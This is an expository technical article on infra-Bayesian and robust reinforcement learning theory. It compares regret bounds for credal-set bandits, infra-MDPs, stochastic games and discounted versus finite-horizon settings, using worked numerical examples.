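A classical learner that replaces a class by a finite cover has the problem that the true hypothesis is probably not in the cover, and its nearest neighbor is slightly false. Credal sets offer a neat way out. Appel and Kosoy enlarge each law in the cover by adding every distribution within ρ of its credal sets. If a law is true, the enlarged version of its neighbor contains everything the law allows, so it is true as well. RUE can then run on the enlarged laws, and its inaccuracy with respect to the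 original class is at most

β ≤ 2 ln(2N(ρ)/δ) + 8Tρ²

for any ρ. The second term is the cost of the enlargement.

In a class with D dimensions, N(ρ) typically grows as (1/ρ)^D. Taking ρ = 1/√T makes the second term 8, and β then grows only as D · log T. The optimism bound is the same as for a finite class.

### How much the coefficient settles

If the DEC shrinks as ε^p for some p and β grows only logarithmically, then ε is about 1/√T, so the regret of E2D is at most of order T^(1−p/2), ignoring logarithms. Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound that applies to every algorithm, but it is weaker than the classical one. The table compares the bounds, leaving out estimation error and logarithmic factors.

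| DEC shrinks as | Upper bound for laws | Lower bound for laws | Classical lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | does not apply | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) | T^(3/4) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) | T^(5/6) |

In the middle row, the best possible regret over a million rounds could be between about 1,000 and 32,000, ignoring constants. In the top row, where the upper bound is best, the general theory gives no lower bound, but for linear laws the √T lower bound for ordinary linear bandits applies.

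The lower bound is weaker because its proof has to evaluate the DEC at a much smaller ε, which in the middle row is about 1/T instead of 1/√T. In the proof, nature imitates the forecast as closely as each law allows, so the agent behaves almost as it would if the forecast were true. Over many rounds, small imperfections in the imitation add up and may change what the agent does. The smaller ε keeps this effect smaller than the regret.

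Even so, the bounds are good enough to answer a coarser question. Appel and Kosoy call a problem learnable if some algorithm has regret of order T^q on every law in the class, for some q below 1. This is stricter than the definition of learnability for discounted rewards, which allows any rate of convergence and a different rate for each law. Their results have two parts:

- If the DEC shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε, and some estimator has inaccuracy and optimism that grow more slowly than T by a power, then E2D learns the class at a power-law rate.
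- If the DEC shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm learns the class at a power-law rate.

A DEC of 1/ln(1/ε) would fall under the second part. E2D could still make the average regret vanish, but only at a rate of about 4/ln T. Reducing the average regret to 0.1 would take e^40 rounds, or more than 10^17.

Appel and Kosoy describe these results as a full characterization of power-law learnability, but the first part requires the condition on estimation. A fast-shrinking DEC alone therefore does not prove that an agent can learn the class. The second part holds without the condition.

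For finite classes, RUE always meets the condition, but learnability is easy to establish for them anyway. An agent can pick one optimal arm for each law and run Exp3 on those arms, which gives regret of order √(|H| · T). The DEC can give a better dependence on the number of laws, since |H| enters the E2D bound only through a logarithm and through the DEC itself.

The characterization is more informative for infinite classes. With finitely many observations, RUE on a cover meets the condition if log N(ρ) grows no faster than some power of 1/ρ. Every finite-dimensional class satisfies this growth bound, as do many larger classes.

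Outside this range, a class may be easy to learn even when estimation is impossible. *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Stochastic Noisy Bandits* (2024) makes this point about the classical DEC. If the noise in the rewards can have any distribution, no estimator can learn the reward distributions, so the DEC bounds are uninformative. Yet an agent with two arms can just compare their average rewards. Laws can remove some of this difficulty, because a law can specify an arm's mean reward and leave the noise to nature. The agent then only has to estimate the mean.

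### A better bound for linear laws

Linear laws are a good test of the theory, because Kosoy had already proved a bound for them with IUCB. Appel and Kosoy consider finitely many arms and outcomes, though neither number appears in their bound. They show that for small ε the DEC is at most

16 · (1/S + 1) · R · √(D_W · D_Z) · ε · ln(1/ε)

where S and R are the geometric parameters from the analysis of IUCB, D_W is the number of equations and D_Z is the dimension of the parameter space.

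The proof uses a minimax theorem to let the opponent commit to its weights over laws first. The agent then draws a law at random according to those weights and plays the best arm for that law. If the forecast reward for this arm is below the law's guarantee, the forecast must lie outside the law's credal set, so the agent gets evidence against either the forecast or the law. Because the equations are linear in the parameters, laws can disagree with the forecast in only D_Z independent ways, so the opponent cannot keep finding new arms where a law disagrees with the forecast but seems to agree with it on every other arm.

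The class has a covering dimension of at most 2D_Z, so β is of order D_Z · log T. Substituting ε = √(β/T) into the bound on the DEC gives a regret of

Õ( (1/S + 1) · R · D_Z · √(D_W · T) )

This bound grows with D_Z, compared with D_Z² for IUCB. One factor of √D_Z comes from the DEC and the other from estimation. This matches Chen and colleagues' explanation of why the classical DEC alone gives √(dT) instead of d√T.

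For the patient with three symptoms, where D_Z = 10, D_W = 5, S = 1 and R is at most 12, the new coefficient of √T is about 540. The earlier bound, as Appel and Kosoy quote it, has a coefficient of about 5,400. (The figure of 4,600 given earlier comes from the thesis's own formula, which depends slightly differently on S and D_W.) Rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1, so a bound on average regret is informative only once it drops below 1. Without constants and logarithms, the new bound does so after about 290,000 rounds, or 24,000 years of monthly treatment, compared with 29 million rounds for the earlier bound. With the constants and logarithms included, the new bound takes nearly 3 trillion rounds.

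The improvement requires more computation. RUE needs a bettor for every law in the cover, and for this patient and a million rounds, the cover in Appel and Kosoy's proof could have about 10^86 laws. E2D also solves a minimax problem over the whole class in every round. Appel and Kosoy do not address computational efficiency, and Kosoy and Pathak list finding efficient learners in this general setting as an open problem.

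## What has been proved for infra-MDPs?

An *infra-MDP* is an infra-POMDP in which the agent sees the current state. For each state s and action a, the infra-MDP has a credal set P(s, a) of distributions over the reward and the next state. If every credal set has a single member, the infra-MDP is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). Infra-MDPs are also called "robust MDPs" or "crisp supra-MDPs".

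Suppose an agent operates a machine that is either working or broken. In each step, the agent can run a working machine hard, for a reward of 1, or gently, for a reward of 0.7. Running the machine gently breaks it with probability 0.1. Running it hard breaks it with a probability between 0.1 and 0.5, which nature picks again each time. A broken machine earns nothing and is repaired with probability 0.5 in each step.

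An infra-MDP is equivalent to a zero-sum stochastic game, a game with states in which one player gains what the other loses. The agent chooses an action, then nature sees it and chooses a distribution from the credal set. If the credal set has finitely many corners, nature only needs to consider those, so here it chooses between a 10% and a 50% risk that the machine breaks. The agent sees the states and rewards but not nature's moves, so when the machine breaks, it cannot tell which risk nature chose.

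### Merging states

A small infra-MDP can summarize a much larger MDP. Suppose the real machine has a thousand levels of wear, and the risk from running it hard is between 0.1 and 0.5 depending on the level. A designer can merge the thousand working states into one. For each action, the merged state's credal set contains the probabilities at each level of wear and all their mixtures. The result is the two-state infra-MDP above.

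The real machine satisfies this law, so a policy earns at least as much on it as the policy guarantees under the law. A bound on maximin regret carries over in the same way. The agent doesn't need to see the wear, because the chance of a breakdown given what it has observed is then a weighted average of the risks at the different levels of wear, and the credal set contains that average because it is convex.

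Merging weakens the guarantee. Suppose that some machines break easily when run hard and others when run gently, but that no machine has both faults. After merging, nature can choose whichever fault the agent's current action triggers. The law then guarantees less than the agent could get from either kind of machine if it knew which kind it had.

### Planning when the law is known

If the agent knows the credal sets and the task has a fixed number of steps, it can find the best policy by working backwards from the end. Let V_n(s) be the highest expected reward that the agent can guarantee from state s with n steps left. Then V₀ = 0, and

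V_n(s) = max_a min_{μ∈P(s,a)} E_μ[ r + V_{n−1}(s′) ]

where r is the reward and s′ is the next state.

With one step left, the agent should run the machine hard, for a reward of 1. With two steps left, running it hard guarantees only 1 + 0.5 · 1 = 1.5, because nature picks the 50% risk. Running it gently guarantees 0.7 + 0.9 · 1 = 1.6. With three steps left, running it hard guarantees 2.05 and running it gently guarantees 2.19. The best policy is therefore to run the machine gently until the last step and then run it hard.

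This calculation needs one minimization for each combination of step, state and action. Each minimization is fast if the credal set is given as a list of its corners, since the agent can check every corner.

If the task never ends and the agent discounts later rewards, some optimal policy is stationary, meaning its action depends only on the current state. If an agent following any optimal policy switches at some step to the policy that is optimal from its current state, the switch cannot lower the guarantee, because Nature's options depend only on the state and action. Making this switch at the first step, then the second, and so on gives a stationary policy in the limit.

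With γ = 0.9, always running the machine gently guarantees a discounted total of about 6.0, compared with 5.5 for always running it hard. If the machine stayed at the level of wear where the risk is 10%, running it hard would earn about 8.6. An agent that knows only the merged law gives up this extra reward, and the loss does not count as maximin regret.

### Why states make learning harder

When the agent doesn't know the credal sets, it is tempting to estimate the transition probabilities from experience and plan with the estimates. Lim, Xu and Mannor, in *Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2013), give an example where this fails. Suppose that an agent has three routes:

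- Route 1 always gives an average reward of 0.5 per step.
- Route 2 leads to junction X. From there, nature sends the agent either to a good region, with an average reward of 0.6, or to junction Y.
- Route 3 leads straight to junction Y. From there, nature sends the agent either to the good region or to a bad one, with an average reward of 0.25.

At first, nature always sends the agent to the good region, and the agent spends L steps on each of routes 2 and 3. For the next L steps, nature makes route 2 lead through Y to the bad region. By the end, the agent has seen Y lead equally often to the good and bad regions, so it values Y at 0.425. It has also seen X lead equally often to the good region and to Y, so it values X at about 0.51. That is still above 0.5, so the agent stays on route 2, although its actual average reward there has fallen to 0.425. Over the 3L steps it earns 1.45L, less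 than the 1.5L that route 1 would have guaranteed.

The mistake comes from using what happened on route 3 to evaluate route 2. Nature's choices can depend on the whole history, so Y may behave differently depending on how the agent got there.

An agent that kept a separate average for each complete policy would detect the fall. The running-average strategy for bandits works this way, and so do adversarial bandit algorithms. But with A actions, S states at each step and H steps per episode, there are A^(SH) deterministic policies, and Liu and colleagues note that the regret of this approach grows with the square root of that number. For A = 4 and S = H = 10, there are about 10^60 policies.

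### A bandit in every state

Tian and colleagues, whose combination lock showed that hindsight regret can be exponential in H, also gave an efficient algorithm with low maximin regret. Their algorithm, V-ol, never estimates transition probabilities. It runs a separate adversarial bandit algorithm for each state at each step of the episode, and keeps an estimate of the reward still to come from that state. In each step it does the following:

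1. Draw an action from the current state's bandit algorithm.
2. Observe the reward and the next state, and add the estimated value of the next state to the reward.
3. Give this sum to the bandit algorithm as the payoff of the action.
4. Move the current state's estimated value towards the sum plus a bonus, which is larger for states the agent has rarely visited.

Over T episodes, the regret of V-ol is at most

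Õ( H² · (SAT²)^(1/3) )

once T is at least H³SA. Here S is the largest number of states at any one step, and each step's reward is between 0 and 1, so an episode can pay up to H.

The players in Tian and colleagues' games move at the same time, but the result still applies to infra-MDPs, because one can treat a list of responses, one for each action the agent might take, as a single move by the opponent. The number of lists may be huge, but the bound does not depend on how many moves the opponent has. In their model, however, the opponent's choices within an episode depend only on the current step and state, although they can change between episodes. In an infra-MDP, nature can also react to earlier events in the same episode.

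The regret grows as T^(2/3) rather than √T because the value estimates lag behind changes in nature's behavior. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a two-step game. If the second step gives a reward of 1 in the first 990,000 of a million episodes and 0 in the last 10,000, a running average of these rewards never falls below 0.99. Over the last 10,000 episodes, this average therefore credits the bandit algorithm at the first step with nearly 10,000 in reward that the agent never gets.

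Forgetting old data faster reduces the lag but leaves less data to learn from. If the agent effectively remembers the last W visits to a state, the lag can add about W to the regret, and repeatedly relearning which actions are good adds about T/√W. These two amounts are equal when W = T^(2/3), and each is then about T^(2/3). Liu and colleagues prove that a close relative of V-ol cannot beat this rate with any fixed setting of its forgetting parameter, even if the opponent changes its policy only once.

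### The √T bound

Appel and Kosoy improve the rate to √T by using E2D and treating each episode as one round. The regret is at most

Õ( H · √(S³AT) )

This bound scales rewards differently. It assumes that the infra-MDP is *1-bounded*, meaning that nature has at least one permitted way of behaving that keeps every policy's expected total reward for the rest of the episode at or below 1, from any state at any step. This limits the expected reward an agent can guarantee, but an episode's total reward can still exceed 1 if nature behaves differently. Dividing rewards by H makes any infra-MDP 1-bounded if its original rewards are between 0 and 1 per step.

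The first part of the proof bounds the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC). Appel and Kosoy use a modified measure of forecast error that suits episodes, and show that the DEC is then at most

2 · √(2(HSA + 1)) · ε

The regret bound depends on the number of combinations of step, state and action, not on the number of policies. In the classical proof for ordinary MDPs, the agent chooses at random among several policies. Appel and Kosoy show that one *Markov policy* is enough, which is a policy whose action probabilities depend only on the step and the state.

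The second part concerns forecasting. A credal set can be any closed convex set, so infinitely many parameters may be necessary to describe an infra-MDP, and no finite amount of data could determine them all. Appel and Kosoy therefore restrict the forecaster to *partial halfspace* models. For each step and state, such a model recommends one action and places a single restriction on it:

E[ f(s′) + r ] ≥ c

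Here f assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each possible next state, and c is a constant. The model leaves the outcomes of all other actions open. Specifying the model takes about S numbers for each of the HS combinations of step and state, so the forecaster's total inaccuracy β is of order HS², ignoring logarithmic factors.

The last part shows that this small class is sufficient. Every 1-bounded infra-MDP has a *surrogate*, a partial halfspace model that is true whenever the infra-MDP is true. Low regret on the surrogate implies low regret on the infra-MDP. Backward induction suggests how to build one: the recommended action is the optimal one, f is the guaranteed future reward from the next state, and c is the guaranteed reward from the current state.

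For the working machine with two steps left (and rewards on their original scale), the surrogate recommends running it gently. Its restriction is that the expected reward plus the probability that the machine still works is at least 1.6, which holds because 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6. The surrogate contains no information about running the machine hard, but an agent that follows its recommendations still gets the full maximin value. The agent can therefore ignore most of an infra-MDP's details and learn only what it needs to secure the guarantee.

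E2D's regret is about T times the DEC at ε = √(β/T). Substituting the two results gives T · √(HSA) · √(HS²/T) = H · √(S³AT).

### When the newer bound is better

To compare the two bounds, divide the rewards in Tian and colleagues' setting by H. Their bound becomes H · (SAT²)^(1/3). Without constants and logarithms, Appel and Kosoy's bound is smaller when

S^(3/2) · A^(1/2) · T^(1/2) < S^(1/3) · A^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

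which simplifies to T > S⁷A. The length of the episodes cancels out. With 10 states and 4 actions, the crossover is at 40 million episodes.

The table shows how many episodes must pass before each bound limits average regret to a given share of the largest possible reward, for S = H = 10 and A = 4.

| Average regret per episode | V-ol | E2D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (uninformative) | 40,000 | 400,000 |
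| 0.1 | 40 million | 40 million |
| 0.01 | 40 billion | 4 billion |

V-ol thus has the better guarantee until the agent is within about 10% of the maximin value. Doubling the number of states makes this advantage last for 128 times as many episodes, and with 20 states it lasts for about 5 billion.

The √T rate cannot be improved, because ordinary MDPs are a special case of infra-MDPs. Liu and colleagues quote a lower bound for ordinary MDPs that becomes √(HSAT) on this scale. Appel and Kosoy's bound is larger by a factor of S√H, or about 32 in the example, and it is not known how much of this gap reflects the extra difficulty of infra-MDPs.

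### The search for an efficient algorithm

V-ol stores about HSA numbers and does little computation per step. E2D needs far more computation because it solves a minimax problem in every round. Appel and Kosoy ask whether any polynomial-time algorithm has regret of √T times a polynomial in H, S and A. Planning in infra-MDPs is easy when the credal sets are simple, so the difficulty must come from learning.

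Efficient algorithms with √T regret exist for some easier problems, such as games in which the agent sees the opponent's moves. Tian and colleagues give one for this case, and its regret depends on the number of moves available to the opponent. In the machine example, this would require the agent to see the risk that nature picked each time, not just whether the machine broke. Appel and Kosoy consider this assumption unnatural.

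Lim and colleagues study another case, in which the agent already knows the credal set of possible distributions for each state and action, but not whether nature can choose freely from it or must always use the same member. Their algorithm, OLRM, starts by treating every distribution as fixed and keeps checking whether the states it reaches are as valuable as its estimates predict. If they are worse by more than chance would explain, it assumes from then on that nature picks the worst distribution in the known set.

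On the three routes, OLRM would eventually detect that the junctions lead to worse places than it had predicted. Its regret over T episodes is at most Õ(S · H^(3/2) · √(AT)) when the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. It plans by ordinary backward induction, which is fast for simple credal sets. Appel and Kosoy describe OLRM's setting as a very narrow special case of theirs.

Much of the 2025 work on online robust MDPs solves a different problem. In *ORVIT* (2025) and *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025), the agent trains in one fixed "nominal" environment. Its regret measures how well each of its policies would do if nature later changed the probabilities in the worst permitted way. For the machine, the risk from running it hard might be 10% throughout training, while regret is calculated as if it were 50%. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally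 Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) proves that regret must also grow at least as fast as √T in a setting of this kind. The data in these settings come from fixed probabilities, so the agent can estimate those probabilities in the usual way. This suits a robot that trains in a simulator, but an infra-Bayesian agent has to learn while nature is already making its choices.

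Two results from 2026 come closer. In their earlier paper, Liu and colleagues modified an algorithm related to V-ol to adjust to how much the opponent's policy changes. The algorithm compares its optimistic value estimates with the rewards it receives, and restarts with a different forgetting rate when the gap grows too large. If the opponent plays L long stretches, each with a fixed policy, regret over T episodes grows as the smaller of √(LT) and T^(2/3). For a million episodes and ten stretches, √(LT) is about 3,200 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, ignoring other factors. If the opponent changes its policy in every episode, the algorithm may do no better than V-ol.

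Their November paper achieves √T regret against any opponent. The algorithm keeps many candidate tables, each predicting the future reward from every state. Each candidate has its own action probabilities, and the agent mixes them with weights that can differ from state to state. After an episode, the agent lowers the weight of candidates whose predictions for successive states were inconsistent. The surrogates in Appel and Kosoy's proof are based on the same idea, that an agent needs to learn only a table of guaranteed values.

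The result covers infra-MDPs by the same list-of-responses argument as V-ol, and it restricts nature's behavior within an episode in the same way. When scaled to match Appel and Kosoy's bound, the regret is at most Õ(H^(3/2) · S · √(AT)), which is smaller than theirs when episodes have fewer than S steps. But with ten states at each of ten steps and a million episodes, there can be up to about 10^700 tables by Liu and colleagues' formula. They list a polynomial-time version as an open problem, so as of November 2026 nobody has found an efficient algorithm with √T regret when nature's choices are hidden and unrestricted.

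### One unbroken stream of experience

All of these bounds except E2D's general theorem rely on episodes that restart every H steps. Without restarts, the natural standard is v*, the highest long-run average reward per step that the agent can guarantee. Regret over N steps is then N · v* minus the reward the agent collects.

An opponent might permanently trap the agent in a bad state before the agent has learned to avoid it. Wei, Hong and Lu (2017) rule this out in *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* by assuming one of two conditions. The weaker condition is that, whatever policy the opponent uses, the agent can reach any state within D steps on average. The stronger condition is that the agent reaches every state within D steps on average whatever policies both players use.

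Their algorithm, UCSG, counts how often each state and pair of moves leads to each next state. From these counts it works out which games are still plausible, picks the one with the highest maximin value, and follows the best policy for that game. It plans again when the count for any state and pair of moves has doubled.

*A Bayesian Learning Algorithm for Unknown Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2021) improves the rate, with a guarantee for Bayes regret, by using posterior sampling, in which the agent draws a game at random from its posterior and plays the best policy for it. Cravic, Gast and Gaujal (2023), in *Decentralized model-free reinforcement learning in stochastic games with average-reward objective*, aim to reduce computation instead. Their algorithm, DONQ-learning, updates a table of values directly without building a model of the game, so it needs less time and memory than the other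 two algorithms.

In the table, A and B are the numbers of moves available to the agent and the opponent. Logarithms are left out.

| Algorithm | Condition | Regret over N steps |
|---|---|---|
| UCSG | stronger | D³S⁵AB + DS · √(ABN) |
| UCSG | weaker | (DS²AB · N²)^(1/3) |
| Posterior sampling | weaker | order √N, for Bayes regret |
| DONQ-learning | weaker | D · (SAB)^(1/3) · N^(2/3), in expectation |

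For DONQ-learning, the high-probability bound is worse, growing as N^(3/4). Cravic and colleagues trace the difference to random variation that can arise when the opponent plays badly and that averages out in expectation.

All of these algorithms need to observe the opponent's moves. Lim and colleagues have a version of OLRM that does not, for interaction that isn't divided into episodes. Its bound is similar to that of the episodic version, but the agent must again know the credal sets in advance. None of these results covers an infra-MDP in which the credal sets are unknown and nature's choices are hidden. Kosoy's theorem on communicating infra-POMDPs covers this case but provides no rate.

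The episodic bounds can fill part of this gap. Suppose that the agent has a way to get from any state to any other within D steps on average, whatever nature does. It can then cut the stream into blocks of H steps and treat each block as an episode in which nature chooses the first state. The guaranteed reward for a block is at least Hv* − D, because starting from the worst state costs at most the D steps it takes to reach the best one. By Appel and Kosoy's bound, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the total regret over N steps is then at most about

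H^(3/2) · √(S³AN) + DN/H

If H is about N^(1/5), both terms grow as N^(4/5). Using V-ol in the same way gives an efficient algorithm whose regret grows as N^(6/7), provided nature's choices within a block depend only on the step and state. Halving the average regret takes 32 times as many steps at the first rate and 128 times as many at the second.

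## What do discounting and finite horizons change?

The theorems on learnability concern discounted reward, while the regret rates for bandits and infra-MDPs concern total reward over a number of rounds. Guarantees about time come in three kinds:

- A *limit guarantee* ensures that discounted regret tends to 0 as γ tends to 1, at no particular rate.
- A *fixed-horizon guarantee* bounds the regret after N rounds of an agent that knows N from the start.
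- An *anytime guarantee* bounds the regret of a single policy after every number of rounds.

Learnability is a guarantee in the limit, while the √N bounds for IUCB and E2D hold for a fixed horizon N, because both algorithms use N to set their parameters. IUCB uses N only to set the noise margin η, which grows as √(ln N), so planning for a billion rounds instead of a million raises η by about 22%, but Kosoy leaves an anytime version to future work.

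An agent that knows γ also knows roughly how long its rewards will matter. *Exploration Bonus for Regret Minimization in Undiscounted Discrete and Continuous Markov Decision Processes* (2018) makes this point about ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner usually knows either the episode length H or the effective horizon 1/(1−γ).

### Why the policy may depend on γ

The definition of learnability allows a different policy for each γ, and some laws are learnable only if the policy varies with γ. An example is the button that earns nothing until the agent first presses it, at step n, and then earns 1 − 1/n per step. The best time to press is around step 100 for γ = 0.9999 and around step 1,000 for γ = 0.999999. An agent that adjusts its timing to γ gets a normalized reward that approaches 1 as γ does. A policy that always presses at step 100 gets at most 0.99. Randomizing the timing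 doesn't help a policy that is the same for every γ, because every possible time gives less than 1.

Infra-bandits don't need this adjustment. The running-average strategy learns every infra-bandit without knowing γ.

### From one horizon to every horizon

The *doubling trick* turns a fixed-horizon algorithm into an anytime one. The agent runs the algorithm with a horizon of 1 round, then restarts it with a horizon of 2, then 4, then 8, forgetting everything at each restart. If a run of length n has regret at most C√n, the regret after N rounds is at most

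C · (1 + √2 + √4 + … + √(2^k)) ≤ 3.41 · C · √N

where 2^k is the length of the current run. The sum is only a few times its last term, so the forgetting costs a constant factor. According to Besson and Kaufmann (2018), in *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits*, multiplying the horizon by about 2.62 each time is slightly better and gives a factor of 3.33.

Besson and Kaufmann study classical bandits, but the upper bound also holds for maximin regret. A bandit law allows nature the same choices after every history, so the bound for a fresh start applies to each run, even if nature's choices depend on earlier runs. The bound for a full run also holds if the run stops early. If regret were above the bound at that point, nature could give minimum rewards for the rest of the run, and regret would still be above the bound at the end.

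The doubling trick works less well for regret that grows only as log N, as in some bounds for bandits with a gap between the arms. There are about log N runs, and each can contribute regret of up to about log N. Besson and Kaufmann prove that in a classical bandit the total does grow as (log N)² if every run's regret is of order log N. Squaring the horizon at each restart instead of doubling it preserves a logarithmic bound. It does not preserve a √N bound, because the current run may have a planned length close to N².

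### Discounted regret in a bandit

An anytime bound for a bandit also gives a rate for discounted reward. Let v be the maximin value of the true law, and let D_N be N·v minus the agent's expected total reward after N rounds. Suppose D_N ≤ C√N for every N.

Counting rounds from 0, round n adds D_{n+1} − D_n to the shortfall. The normalized discounted regret is therefore

(1−γ) · Σ_{n≥0} γⁿ (D_{n+1} − D_n) = (1−γ)² · Σ_{N≥1} γ^{N−1} D_N

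The two sides are equal because each D_N appears twice on the left, once with weight γ^{N−1} and once with weight −γ^N. This rearrangement is known as summation by parts. Replacing D_N with C√N leaves the sum of γ^{N−1}√N, which for γ close to 1 is about (√π/2)/(1−γ)^{3/2}. The discounted regret is then at most about

0.89 · C · √(1−γ)

For γ = 0.9999, the bound is 0.0089·C. With C = 10 and rewards between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most about 9% of the maximum reward. Halving the bound requires an effective horizon four times as long, just as halving the average regret requires four times as many rounds. More generally, regret that grows as N^p becomes discounted regret that shrinks as (1−γ)^(1−p).

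The derivation uses the bound at every N. An agent with a guarantee for only its first 10,000 rounds might earn no reward afterwards, and at γ = 0.9999 those later rounds carry 37% of the total weight. An agent with a fixed-horizon algorithm therefore has to apply the doubling trick first, which raises the factor from 0.89 to about 3.

For the patient with three symptoms, the better of the two bounds had a coefficient of about 540. After both conversions, the bound on discounted regret is about 1,600·√(1−γ), ignoring the original bound's constants and logarithms. It drops below 1 only when the effective horizon exceeds 2.7 million months, or about 220,000 years.

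### Why the conversion fails in worlds with states

In a bandit, the action with the best guarantee for one round also has the best guarantee for a million rounds. In an infra-MDP, the best policy can depend on how many steps remain. An agent may therefore have low regret whenever it knows the horizon and still do badly when it doesn't.

Suppose that running a machine gently earns 0.7 per step forever, while running it hard earns 1 once and destroys it. The agent knows all this. For any known horizon N, the best plan is to run the machine gently for N−1 steps and then run it hard, which gives no regret. But an agent that uses the doubling trick starts with a horizon of one step, so it destroys the machine immediately and earns nothing from then on. At γ = 0.9999 its normalized reward is 0.0001, compared with 0.7 for always running the machine gently.

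The agent loses less reward if it can recover. When a broken machine takes two steps to repair on average, an agent that acts recklessly at the end of each run loses at most a couple of steps' reward per restart, and there are only about 13 restarts in 10,000 steps.

For recoverable worlds, comparing the agent with v*, the highest long-run average reward it can guarantee, fixes the conversion. Suppose again that the agent can get from any state to any other within D steps on average, whatever nature does. The best discounted guarantee is then at most v* + D(1−γ). Cutting experience into blocks gave regret of order N^(4/5) against v*, and the doubling trick extends this to every N. The discounted regret is therefore of order (1−γ)^(1/5), plus terms of order D(1−γ). This rate is slow. At γ = 0.9999, (1−γ)^(1/5) is still about 0.16 before multiplying by the constants, and halving it requires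 an effective horizon 32 times as long.

Much of the classical work on discounted MDPs avoids the problem by changing the definition of regret. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (2020) adds up, over T steps, the gap between the best value available from the agent's current state and the value of the agent's policy from that state:

Σ_t [ V*(s_t) − V_t^π(s_t) ]

An agent that has destroyed its machine has no further regret by this measure, because no policy could do better from its current state. The 2020 paper describes this as a fundamental limitation of learning online with discounted reward, since low regret does not ensure that the agent has learned a good policy.

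The measure also weights every step equally, however late. With S states and A actions, the best possible regret over T steps is of order √(SAT)/(1−γ)^1.5, apart from logarithms. Since values can be as high as 1/(1−γ), this bound is informative only after about SA effective horizons, or SA/(1−γ) steps. With 10 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.9999, that is 400,000 steps. An agent that discounts from its first step gives all later steps about e^(−40) of the total weight, which is practically zero.

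*Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) shows that, for ordinary MDPs, one algorithm can achieve the optimal rate both for this kind of regret and for regret against the long-run average. The definition of learnability uses discounted regret from the first step, which neither rate bounds.

### What a limit leaves out

The proof that a countable class is learnable if its finite subsets are gives no rate. It uses an agent whose regret on each of the first n laws is below 1/n once γ passes a threshold g_n, and these thresholds can approach 1 arbitrarily slowly or quickly. Suppose that passing the nth threshold takes an effective horizon of 10^n steps. The proof then guarantees a regret below 0.1 at 10 billion steps, and a regret below 0.01 only at 10^100 steps. The guarantee is this weak even for the first law, which may be easy to learn, because the agent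 also has to prepare for the harder laws.

For an agent with a prior, the guarantee also depends on the weight of the true law, because regret under that law is at most the Bayes regret divided by its weight. A Bayes regret of 0.01 limits the regret to 0.08 under a law with weight 1/8, but sets no useful limit under a law with weight 1/1024.

An optimal agent may neglect such a law. The safe lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The slow lever gives nothing for the first 100 presses, and after that it gives either 1 per press or still nothing, depending on the law. An agent that tests the slow lever forgoes about 50 in reward. With an effective horizon of 10,000 steps and a weight of 1/1024 on the law under which the slow lever gives rewards, the expected gain from the test is only about 5, so the agent never tries it. Its regret under that law is 0.49, although its Bayes regret is below 0.0005.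 The test becomes worthwhile at an effective horizon of about 102,000 steps. If the law had a weight of 1/8, about 850 steps would be enough.

This dependence matters for priors that favor simple laws. If each extra bit in a law's description halves its weight, and the Bayes regret shrinks as √(1−γ), then each extra bit quadruples the effective horizon needed for the same guarantee. A law with weight 1/1024 is seven bits longer than one with weight 1/8, so it needs a horizon about 16,000 times as long. The uniform bounds for IUCB and E2D avoid this because they hold with the same constants for every law in the class. IUCB uses no prior over laws, and RUE, the estimator behind E2D, gives every law's bettor the same starting wealth.

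### Why a law may not mention γ

As in the slow lever example, when a delay grows with the effective horizon, patient and impatient agents lose equally by testing it. Matolcsi gives the example of a law under which a hot stove burns the agent for a fixed share of its lifetime and then turns things to gold.

Suppose that leaving the stove alone earns 0.5 per step, a burn earns 0, and gold earns 1. Under one law the stove always burns, and under the other it burns for the first 0.5/(1−γ) touches and makes gold afterwards. Those first touches take up about 39% of the agent's discounted lifetime.

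An agent that completes the test loses about 0.2 if the stove always burns. An agent that never completes it loses at least about 0.1 if the stove would have made gold. An agent gains nothing by stopping halfway, because both laws predict only burns until the test ends. Greater patience doesn't reduce either loss, so no family of policies can learn the pair of laws.

The restriction rules out some laws that designers might want, such as one under which everything the agent has not modeled gives an average reward of at least 0.3 over the agent's discounted lifetime. This law would describe a fairly benign world without specifying any details, but its meaning changes with γ.

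A law could instead require 300 good observations in every 1,000 steps. But in a world that alternates between good and bad spells, each twice as long as the last, every law of this form eventually fails. Requiring an average over infinite time doesn't help either, because for any given γ, nature can satisfy the law while delaying the good observations until they have almost no weight. Such a law therefore guarantees almost nothing under discounting.

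### A rate that allows for traps

Most regret bounds assume either that the world has no traps or that it resets after each episode. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a discounted bound for ordinary reinforcement learning that needs neither assumption. It assumes instead that the agent can hand over any decision to an adviser, then see what the adviser did and what happened next.

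In every state, the adviser must never take an action that reduces the reward achievable in the long run, and it must take a long-run optimal action with probability greater than some ε. In the heaven and hell example, the agent can let the adviser make the first move and reach heaven without knowing beforehand which direction is right.

Delegating every decision would avoid traps but might earn little. In a bandit, for example, no arm is a trap, so an adviser that picks arms at random can satisfy both conditions. The agent therefore has to learn when it can act alone. It starts with N equally likely hypotheses, each an MDP together with a description of how the adviser behaves in it, and works in intervals of T steps:

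1. At the start of an interval, draw a hypothesis at random according to the current posterior weights.
2. In each step, consider the best action under that hypothesis. Take it if the adviser might also take it under every remaining hypothesis, and otherwise delegate.
3. Update the weights after each observation, and discard any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold η.

With T of order (1−γ)^(−1/4) and η of order (1−γ)^(1/4), the normalized regret is at most of order (1−γ)^(1/4). Longer intervals reduce the long-run loss from switching between plans but slow down learning. A lower threshold makes the agent less likely to discard the true hypothesis, but the agent then delegates more. With the chosen values, the losses from all these effects shrink at the same rate.

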